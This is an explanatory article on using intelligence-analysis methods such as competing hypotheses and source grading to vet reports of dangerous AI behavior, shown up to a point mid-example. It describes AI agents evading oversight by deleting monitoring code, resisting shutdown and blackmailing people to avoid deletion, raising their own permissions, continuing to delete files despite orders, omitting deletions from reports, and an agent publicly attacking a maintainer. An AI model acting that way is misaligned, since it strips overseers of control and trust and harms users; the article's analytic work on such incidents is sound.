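# Structured analytic techniques for vetting reports of dangerous AI behavior

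## What are structured analytic techniques, and what would they have to decide about an AI incident?

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's hypotheses, evidence and assumptions visible to other people. American intelligence agencies adopted them for problems in which the evidence is incomplete, the sources may be lying and the analyst's expectations distort the analysis. AI companies, outside testers and regulators face a similar problem whenever someone reports that an AI system has deceived its users, broken out of a test environment or resisted control.

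Suppose an AI company lets a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, work on the company's internal systems. An engineer finds that the agent has deleted a script that monitored it. The head of safety has a few hours to decide whether to raise the alarm, which could mean halting the agent everywhere and perhaps calling a regulator. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, opens with almost this situation. If the agent was merely confused and deleted the script to make the system run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defenses. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated several open models for odd or worrying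 conduct, start from a similar case, in which a lab catches its agent putting a bug in its own monitoring code. They add that a confused model also needs a response, but a very different one.

### Four questions in one report

The engineer's message sounds like a single claim, but the head of safety has to answer four questions about it.

The first question is whether the incident happened. Someone must establish that the script existed, that it is gone, and that the agent's command, not a colleague's cleanup job, removed it. The second is whether the model acted unprompted, since a person may have told the agent to clear out old files, or a tester may have staged the situation to tempt it. The remaining questions are why the model did it and how serious it is.

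People tend to confuse whether an incident happened with why it happened, so they treat a shocking answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguish the two in their audits. They ask whether a test setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. Separately, they ask whether the model failed to recognize a harm or recognized it and went ahead.

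Seriousness is rated on separate scales. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and separately for deception (what it did to avoid detection). The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for policymakers from a Washington think tank, instead describes a range from ordinary errors, through strategic rule-breaking in pursuit of a goal, to lasting malign objectives, which no study has yet demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. The damage an agent does may not match its motive, since a confused agent with enough permissions can delete a company's records and a devious one may do no more than skip a test.

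### Who has to answer, and what they can see

The lab's own safety team sees the most. It can usually open the transcript, the stored record of the model's inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs. The reasoning text, called the chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts or answers, and it may not reflect what drives the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers screen live traffic with automatic filters, send flagged exchanges to slower classifiers and periodically review batches of logs. Labs still miss some problems, and the paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

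Outside evaluators depend on what a developer shows them. For *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. METR often had much less information. Of the 44 incidents in its catalogue, 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. METR warns that such accounts often contain too little information to grade or interpret easily, and that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

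Which incidents reach regulators depends on how the law defines a reportable event. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "serious incident" means harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and companies have between two and fifteen days to report it. A deleted script that hurt nobody does not qualify. California's SB 53 covers some events before any harm occurs. One is a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. To tell whether California's fifteen-day deadline applies, the company in our example therefore needs some view on most of the four questions: whether anyone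 prompted the deletion, whether the agent was deceiving anybody, and how much danger the episode reveals.

Public incident databases have the least information, because their staff work mainly from news stories and, in some cases, reports from the public. Their definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database roughly follows the broad definition, which covers any event in which an AI system's behavior did harm or could have. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that counts only events that did harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases usually lack sensitive material, such as the chain of thought, because disclosure is voluntary. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and to give these records to investigators on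 request. Without them, an outsider may be able to confirm that a script disappeared but have no way to find out why.

### From the CIA to the reform law of 2004

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who moved from operations to analysis in 1975, is the person most responsible for the techniques. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, drawing on cognitive psychology. He argued that people cope badly with uncertainty, and that knowing about their own biases does little to remove them. He thought that a procedure can help by forcing analysts to set out their assumptions and consider alternatives.

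When the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected to the United States, people in the CIA thought he was part of a Soviet "master plot" to penetrate the agency. Heuer himself believed this for a time, but changed his mind after working out what the Soviets would have had to sacrifice for such a deception and testing the theory's predictions. The agency eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine. In 1984 Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for a course on Soviet deception. In ACH, the analyst uses a table to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

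Two disasters turned this specialist interest into official policy. Inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001 focused mostly on poor relations between the CIA and the FBI, though RAND, a research institute, judged that analysis was central there too. The blame over Iraq fell squarely on the analysts. The WMD Commission, which investigated the false conclusions about weapons of mass destruction, found them "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions." In its chapter on analysis, the commission described the analyst's job as telling policymakers what analysts know, what they don't know, what they think, and why.

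Before that commission reported, Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, where appropriate. The act also required regular reviews of finished intelligence to check whether analysts had separated the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. Neither provision names a structured technique, but they gave agencies a duty to do the kind of work Heuer's methods were for, and training followed. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* set out the main techniques for its analysts, and the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a companion volume, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), to support its introductory courses.

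Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found no agency that routinely measured whether structured analytic techniques improved analysis. The few experiments on the techniques had given mixed results.

### The three families

An official guide that Artner and colleagues cite sorts the techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make the assumptions and logic behind a judgment easier to see. They include ACH and the key assumptions check, in which analysts list what must be true for a judgment to hold and test each item. In the case of the deleted script, analysts who judge the deletion to be sabotage are assuming, among other things, that the agent could tell what the script was for, and they can check whether its purpose was written in the file.

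Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view. A team that has convinced itself an agent committed sabotage might appoint a devil's advocate to make the best case the facts allow that the agent was tidying up. Imaginative techniques widen the range of possibilities. In structured brainstorming, a group generates ideas together at the start of a hard problem. An engineer may remember, for example, that last week's instructions to the agent included a line about saving disk space.

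Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, especially on short deadlines. Advocates answer that an early start saves time later in editing and coordination. That helps less when someone must decide the same day, so a company would probably have to start with a short version that lists possible explanations, a few assumptions and the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. This first step is triage, which means deciding quickly which reports deserve a full investigation and in what order.

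### Bias, base rates and evidence that discriminates

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that favors what one already believes. It can lead an AI investigation to overstate or understate the danger. Suppose an agent's chain of thought includes the line "remove monitoring overhead". An engineer who has worried for years about rogue AI reads it as intent to escape oversight, while a colleague whose bonus depends on shipping the agent reads it as a way to improve performance. Each then searches the logs for evidence that supports that reading.

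A base rate is how often a kind of event or cause occurs in general, regardless of the evidence in a particular case. If agents delete thousands of useful files a year by accident and almost never to escape oversight, then an accident is the better first guess about any one deleted file, even a worrying one. Serious incidents can be very rare, even among flagged cases. In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A closer review of those found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as bad, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

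Nobody has a good base rate yet for the motives behind alarming AI behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations, and argues that closer study has mostly led to such explanations. METR's catalogue seems to point the other way, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of them combining overreach with deception. But the essay's examples were chosen to show that alarming behavior can be innocent, while METR kept only the most interesting of more than 100 cheating attempts from its own tests and searched public documents for more misconduct. The head of safety therefore can't use either collection to estimate how often a deleted script means sabotage.

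Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The missing file is poor evidence about motive, since accident and sabotage would both leave it missing. The agent's later apology is not much better, because a confused agent and a devious one might both apologize. But if the transcript shows the agent opening the script, reading a comment that the safety team requires it, and deleting it two steps later, an innocent mix-up looks much less likely.

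### What could explain the deleted script

Most alarming reports come down to one of six explanations, or some mixture of them.

| Explanation | What it would mean for the deleted script | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax or misreport | Someone faked the log, or blamed the agent for a colleague's cleanup | Correct the record |
| Prompting by a person | A user told the agent to delete it, or an attacker planted the instruction in a file the agent read | Deal with the person; restrict whose orders the agent follows |
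| Faulty test setup | Testers gave the agent contradictory orders, or led it to think the script was a dummy | Repair the test and run it again |
| Mistake | The agent took the script for leftover code | Require approval for deletions |
| Recklessness | The agent saw signs that the script mattered and deleted it anyway to finish its task | Cut its permissions; change its training |
| Knowing violation | The agent recognized that its developers wanted the script kept, and deleted it | Contain the agent; search for other violations |

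Real cases show that human instructions can cause behavior that seems to come from the model itself. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which directed Grok to answer a political topic in a specific way. It can also be hard to distinguish prompting from a faulty test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reviews an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction, which told the model to analyze what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The essay also describes models that disabled a mechanism that would have shut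 them down while they worked on math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared when the researchers made clear which instruction took priority.

The last three rows of the table depend on what the system recognized at the time. A mistake is a harmful action the system took without recognizing that it was harmful or unwanted. Recklessness is continuing a task despite signs that this may cause harm. A knowing violation is an action the system took while recognizing that it went against its users' or developers' wishes. Scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, is narrower than a knowing violation, because an agent can knowingly and openly break a rule just to finish its assigned task, without any hidden aim.

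"Misalignment" is the word most likely to cause confusion here. It usually means goals or dispositions in an AI system that lead it to act against what its developers or users intend, but definitions vary. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the word only for knowing violations, as opposed to mistakes. Anthropic also counts recklessness, and CSIS counts any departure from what people intended, including a simple misunderstanding. The essay lists the overly aggressive conduct of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, among its benign explanations, on the ground that the model was overzealous in pursuing the user's goals, while Anthropic describes the same model's reckless actions as a form of misalignment. A regulator who reads that a lab "found no misalignment" should therefore ask which definition the lab used.

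More than one of the six explanations can be true of the same incident. In the four incidents of 2026, a configuration error left test environments open to the internet, and Anthropic concluded that its models had then also acted recklessly.

### Where the comparison with intelligence work breaks down

Someone investigating an AI incident faces many of the same problems as an intelligence analyst. The CIA primer emphasizes that analysts work with incomplete and ambiguous information, and that adversaries may conceal their intentions or capabilities. An AI investigator also works with incomplete and ambiguous evidence, has limited time, and depends on an account from the suspected AI that may be wrong. The reader of the verdict, whether a chief executive or a state official, also needs to see how the investigator reached it.

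Heuer built ACH for a course about a hostile state that was trying to fool the people studying it, but an AI incident may involve no deceiver. It can result from a mistake or a badly built test. A chain of thought can also mislead without anyone lying, if the written reasoning differs from whatever produced the action. An investigator who adopts the counterintelligence outlook along with the techniques risks mistaking a cleanup command for part of a plot.

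Intelligence analysts also know a bias called mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave much as we would in their place. The danger is probably greater with AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after testers slipped fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the model took the material for a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content a model reads) and had learned in training to ignore such things. An analyst looking for a human motive would more naturally have suspected loyalty to Anthropic. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also questions whether a model always has one coherent motive. One part of a model's internal machinery might drive an action while another registers disapproval of it.

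The biggest difference is an advantage for the AI investigator, who can come close to rerunning an incident with one detail changed. An analyst in 2002 could not do that with the Iraqi government. The technique is usually called resampling, and it means rerunning a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the transcript, to see whether the model's behavior changes. The head of safety could remove the line about disk space and count how often the agent still deletes the script. *Model Incrimination*, a study of whether concerning behavior reflects misalignment, found that simple methods such as reading the chain of thought and altering the environment were highly effective. However, confounding factors limited confidence in its conclusion that one model had not known it was going against the user's wishes.

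The company can rerun the incident only if it kept the transcript and a snapshot of the files as they stood at the time. Even then, the rerun may be imperfect, because the agent may have used live outside services that have since changed, and a model that recognizes an investigation may behave differently in it. The company needs to save the transcript and snapshot right away, whatever the head of safety decides about the alarm.

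## Did the reported behavior happen, and can the source be trusted?

Most reports of alarming AI behavior arrive without a saved transcript, which would settle many questions about what happened. Instead, they come as a screenshot on social media, a customer's complaint or a secondhand story in the news. Someone has to check that an agent deleted a script before anyone asks why. Intelligence services have had a system for grading unverified reports since the Second World War.

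### Two grades for every report

British naval intelligence developed the system, which is why people call it the Admiralty Code, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source, based on how often the source has been right before, and a number for the credibility of the information, based on how well it fits everything else the officer knows. Officers should decide the two separately, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

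In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course what probabilities the grades meant to them. The table lists the Army's labels at the time and the average probability the captains gave that a report carrying only that grade was true.

| Source | Label | Average chance | Information | Label | Average chance |
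|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
| F | Cannot be judged | – | 6 | Cannot be judged | – |

The captains disagreed widely, even though the averages look orderly. "Possibly true" meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another, and their figures for "not usually reliable" ran from 15% to 70%. An officer who rates a source D may mean that it is nearly always wrong, while the reader thinks it is right more often than not.

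Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent. The others assumed that a source graded C would most likely come with information graded 3. Samet also describes an earlier Army field exercise in which the letter and number matched in 87% of the graded reports, and B2 alone made up 74%. A grade that common does little to help the reader tell reports apart. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to be right, but the grades are supposed to help identify the exceptions. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answers about 15% of the time on the source and 49% of the time on the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grading. Samet proposed replacing both scales with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record.

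More recent experiments have not strengthened the case for the code. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and to 175 members of the public. Both groups used the grades in much the same way, so any training the analysts had seems to have made little difference. An overlapping team had found in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) that analysts judged a report less consistently when its two grades conflicted, as in A5. That pattern disappeared when Kelly and colleagues rescored the earlier data with a different measure of error, so it remains unclear whether conflicting grades have this effect.

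An anonymous account with no history gets an F, and a kind of AI behavior that nobody has seen before gets a 6. These grades mean that the officer has nothing to judge the report by, not that it is false. The most novel and frightening reports will tend to start at F6, and the code can't rank them. The code is still worth using because it makes someone write down separate judgments of the source and the claim. Software for tracking cyberattacks, such as OpenCTI, already offers it as a setting.

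### Who could have faked it?

Analysts who suspect deception ask whether anyone would gain if the report were believed, whether that person could have made or altered the evidence, and whether they, or people like them, have done so before. They also ask who could have steered the source or tampered with it before the report arrived. Counterintelligence officers ask these questions about hostile governments, but the questions work just as well for a prankster who edits an image.

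A screenshot of a chatbot threatening its user is easy to fake, because nearly anyone can change the words on a web page before capturing it. Someone might do this to get attention, to act on a grudge against the company or to sell a product. The older posts on the account that shared the screenshot may show whether its owner often posts jokes. Even if the text is unaltered, the owner may have cropped out a message asking the chatbot to play a villain.

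A shared chat link is better evidence because it opens a page on the AI company's own site that displays the stored conversation, so the user can't easily rewrite the model's words. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI misbehavior that people report on social media, even calls such links impossible to fake. But the user may have controlled what the model did through custom instructions or earlier conversations that the page doesn't display. The link is therefore good evidence that the model wrote the words but much weaker evidence that it wrote them unprompted.

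A full log of an agent's commands, files and times is harder to forge, because an investigator can compare it with records kept elsewhere, such as a server's own list of deletions. But the company holds the log and may have a commercial reason to release only part of it. If the agent could write to the folder where the log was stored, the investigator also needs a copy that the agent could not reach. The thinking that Claude's users see is another model's summary, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, so a sinister phrase in it may not have come from the original model.

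Investigators should usually give a model's confession less weight than any other evidence. A user who asks "why did you lie to me?" has already suggested that the model lied, and chatbots often go along with what users suggest. A model questioned in a new session may have no record of what it did, in which case its answer can only be a guess. The user can also keep asking until they get an answer that satisfies them. Even without pressure, a model's statements about its own beliefs can mislead investigators. A confession is still useful as a lead. If an agent admits to deleting three files, investigators can check whether they are missing.

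### The 698 incidents of *Scheming in the wild*

Most evidence of scheming has come from staged tests, and critics have objected to it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized some studies for basing claims about scheming on anecdotes. The institute then funded Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to look for evidence from ordinary use. They collected posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

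The study's search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a chat link. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then screened them and kept 183,420. The study's abstract calls these "transcripts", but many were just posts that included a picture and that the model had flagged as suspicious.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the strength of its evidence from 0 to 9. A post with no transcript was supposed to score 0. To score 5, a post had to provide clear evidence of misalignment or covertness, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. The evidence could still be partial, the behavior minor or the credibility somewhat doubtful. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when unsure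 and to "default to mundane error" when it could not tell an error from scheming. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5.

Many of those posts described the same events. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The team then reviewed every group of three or more posts. One case, in which an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 posts. After merging, 698 incidents remained.

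To check the scoring, two human experts graded 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two humans reached 0.70. Of nine language models, Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.77 against the humans' consensus. This doesn't show that it judges better than a human expert, because an average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's alone and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which tends to inflate the top score. Both figures measure agreement about how a post looks, so a skillful fake that fooled both the humans and the model would increase agreement.

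Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a report could be inauthentic:

- Someone doctored the screenshot.
- The exchange was real, but the user lied about it or exaggerated.
- The model made an ordinary error that the user took for scheming.
- The behavior came from an experiment, not from real use.

Their main defense against all four was the scoring prompt, which told the model to mark down jokes, promotions, unclear context and likely mistakes. This probably removed many bad posts. But the model saw one post at a time, so it could not consider whether the poster had a history of hoaxes or recover what someone had cropped out. Its score combines the reliability of the source and the credibility of the claim in one number, although the model had almost no information about the source. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, and they suggest that anyone who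 needs a further safeguard contact the people who posted.

In one of the researchers' more dramatic examples, a screenshot appears to show the model that summarizes Claude's reasoning refusing to pass on hidden, encoded text. The researchers offer this as possible evidence that one model was trying to deceive another, but acknowledge that they can't verify the transcript. A user might have produced a similar screenshot by pasting encoded text into the chat.

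Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold, so growth in complaints about AI does not fully explain the increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the share of them that became incidents nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%. The statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation.

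None of this establishes that models became more inclined to scheme. Showing that would require knowing how often models could have misbehaved, and nobody outside the companies has that figure. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, came out during the study, as did several stronger coding models. If people ran five times as many agents in February as in October, an unchanged rate of misbehavior would produce about the same rise. Users may also have learned to post better screenshots, perhaps after seeing the inbox story spread. The researchers accept most of these alternatives. The rise is a good reason to ask AI companies for their own figures on incidents per task.

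The total of 698 is also uncertain. Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would leave 182. The two human experts discussed a post only when their scores differed by more than two points, so one-point disagreements went undiscussed. The total also includes some double counts. The team split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although by its own descriptions one was a later report of the same database deletion and another was a follow-up on the same wiped codebase. The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", so a model apparently helped with the step meant to catch such errors. A few duplicates hardly change the total, but they show how much it depends on what counts as one incident. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 cases of agents exceeding the limits of its tests in July 2026. An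 outsider working from posts about them could have counted 19 incidents, but the institute explained that they were not separate, since most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

The study's labels are harder to interpret as evidence of motive. Scheming has to be both covert and misaligned, but the study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need only one of the two. Under its scoring prompt, a single action that departs from the user's request counts as misalignment, so a great many mistakes qualify. In one listed case, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive after, by the researchers' own description, misinterpreting an instruction to clear the cache. The researchers concede that limited ability might better explain several of the most harmful cases, and that scheming is difficult to establish in any single incident.

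Other cases are harder to explain as confusion. In one, OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it had permission only to read files, then raised its own permissions and wrote one. In another, an agent that could not delete files by the usual method found a different way to delete them. If the screenshots are genuine, both cases look more like recklessness or a knowing violation than a mistake, and these reports most warrant a request for the full log.

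### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Only one incident in the study scored 8, and none scored 9. It began in February 2026, when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

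Evidence beyond Shambaugh's own account confirms that this happened. The proposal, the rejection and the attack were all public, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, described them on February 12. Long lists of coverage can be misleading, though, because entries can share a source. The AI Incident Database has several reports on the case, but some of them are Shambaugh's own blog posts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, records the nearly 700 cases of *Scheming in the wild* as a separate incident, so a reader who finds the figure in both places still has only one source for it.

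In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh investigated whether the agent had acted on its own. Records from GitHub, the site where the code is kept, showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. A person could hardly have kept up that pace by hand, but someone could have sent the agent an instruction at any point during those hours.

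The operator then came forward anonymously and said that the agent was a "social experiment" that ran with little supervision, and that nobody had ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. Typical instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole.

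On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His reasons cover most of what a deception analyst would consider.

A hoaxer could have had a financial motive, because someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably did it. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which is odd behavior for a troll. A hoaxer would not have had the opportunity to write the posts by hand, because they contained a lot of research and came too fast. The punctuation is slight evidence that the operator didn't write them, since the operator's statement used curly apostrophes and the agent's posts used straight ones. The case is weakest on control of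 the source. There are no logs beyond the agent's GitHub activity, the operator could have invented the personality file, and no single company had the whole record because the agent had switched between models from several companies.

On the Admiralty scale, the existence of the attack would be rated 1. The claim that the agent acted alone would be rated F for its source, whose reliability nobody can judge, and about 2 for its credibility, since Shambaugh's 75% estimate is close to what Samet's captains meant by "probably true". Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more confident. They write that further investigation appears to point to strategic misalignment, not malicious prompting, but they cite the operator's file in support, and the operator has the most to gain from blaming the agent.

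Even if the agent did act alone, the case fits the paper's title poorly. The agent did not act covertly, since it attacked Shambaugh in public under its own account name. It is also unclear whether it knowingly went against its operator's wishes, because many of its instructions encouraged a fight. The agent's own explanation doesn't help, because in one comment it referred to guidance from its operator but also indicated that it had deployed itself and written that guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to place much trust in the comment.

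The coverage also contained errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. 404 Media covered the retraction in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh, who was careful about almost everything else, cited an estimate that humans masquerading as bots had produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, but the research behind that number measured something different.

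### The humans behind Moltbook

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gathers the evidence that people were behind much of the reported behavior on Moltbook. Security researchers at Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its claimed 1.5 million agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

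Li added a test based on timing. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, to look at the forum and perhaps write something. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should post irregularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result of 0.3 means the gaps typically vary by 30% of their average, and a result of 2 means they are very uneven. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

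Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Shambaugh presumably had the second figure in mind. That figure measures the share of accounts rather than of activity, and it is based on fewer than a fifth of the agents in the data. A "human-influenced" account was also not necessarily a human pretending to be a bot, because an owner who tells an agent to post something right away would produce the same uneven rhythm.

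The security breach happened to provide a partial check on the timing measure. It took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and afterward every owner had to log their agents in again. If irregular timing is a sign of an attentive owner, accounts with irregular timing should have come back first, and they did. They made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent evidence that the measure detects human attention, but not that humans wrote the posts. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human direction in the posts, and found no significant link between those signs and the timing.

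Li then traced six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four had signs of human involvement, either in the timing of the first accounts to post about them or in how sharply the topic faded after the restart. The platform's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. This doesn't prove that people scripted all of it, but it removes the main reason for alarm, the belief that the agents had come up with these ideas by themselves. Searching for the original post was enough to expose the screenshots of posts that had never existed.

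## How does the analysis of competing hypotheses work on an AI incident?

Once the head of safety knows that the agent deleted its monitoring script without being told to, the next question is why. Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant for cases in which several explanations fit most of the facts. According to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of Heuer's 1999 book that sets out the method, analysts usually pick the answer that feels right and check only that the evidence supports it, without noticing that the same evidence supports other answers too.

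This example is invented, including its numbers. A coding agent was working on a slow build, the process that turns source code into a working program. It deleted a script that monitored its actions and also slowed the build. The agent complained about slow builds in its chain of thought, and its final summary doesn't mention the deletion. The company has the transcript and has ruled out a hoax, an instruction from a person and a faulty test setup.

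### Heuer's eight steps

**Step 1** is to list the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds, because individuals are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer thought that more than seven might be unmanageable. Here the team has three: mistake (the agent mistook the script for leftover code), recklessness (it ignored signs that the script mattered, to speed up the build) and deliberate evasion (it acted to escape monitoring, a kind of knowing violation).

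Heuer warned against dropping a hypothesis just because nobody has found evidence for it. The hypothesis is then unproven, but disproving it takes positive evidence against it. His main example is deception, because an opponent who deceives well leaves few traces. The team should therefore keep deliberate evasion on the list of hypotheses even if nobody finds a plan for it in the agent's reasoning.

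In **step 2**, the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should and shouldn't see if it were true. The incomplete summary goes on the list because an agent that knew the deletion mattered and had nothing to hide would probably have mentioned it.

In **step 3**, the analyst builds a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Heuer filled it in with pluses and minuses. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the five-point scale that analysts often use now: −2 for highly inconsistent, −1 for inconsistent, 0 for neutral or not applicable, 1 for consistent and 2 for highly consistent. The analyst works across each row, comparing one item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next.

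| Evidence | Mistake | Recklessness | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script is gone | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| The summary omits the deletion | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| The reasoning complains of slow builds | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−1** | **0** | **0** |

**Step 4** is to refine the matrix. The missing script fits all three hypotheses equally well, so the analysts move its row to a separate list of evidence they considered. They may also reword the hypotheses, merge any two that no evidence can distinguish, or add one they overlooked.

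In **step 5**, the analysts work down the columns and try to eliminate hypotheses. They add up only the negative ratings and rank first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mistake scores −1, while recklessness and evasion tie for first place at 0. The tie doesn't give much help to someone deciding whether to shut the agent down.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) taught analysts a version of ACH that also adjusts for the credibility of the evidence. A single inconsistent rating counts as 1 point against a hypothesis, but as 1.4 if the evidence is highly credible and 0.7 if it is less credible. A saved transcript would raise the score against the mistake hypothesis to 1.4, and a customer's memory of the summary would lower it to 0.7. Neither change would break the tie between the other two hypotheses, because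 they have no inconsistent ratings to adjust.

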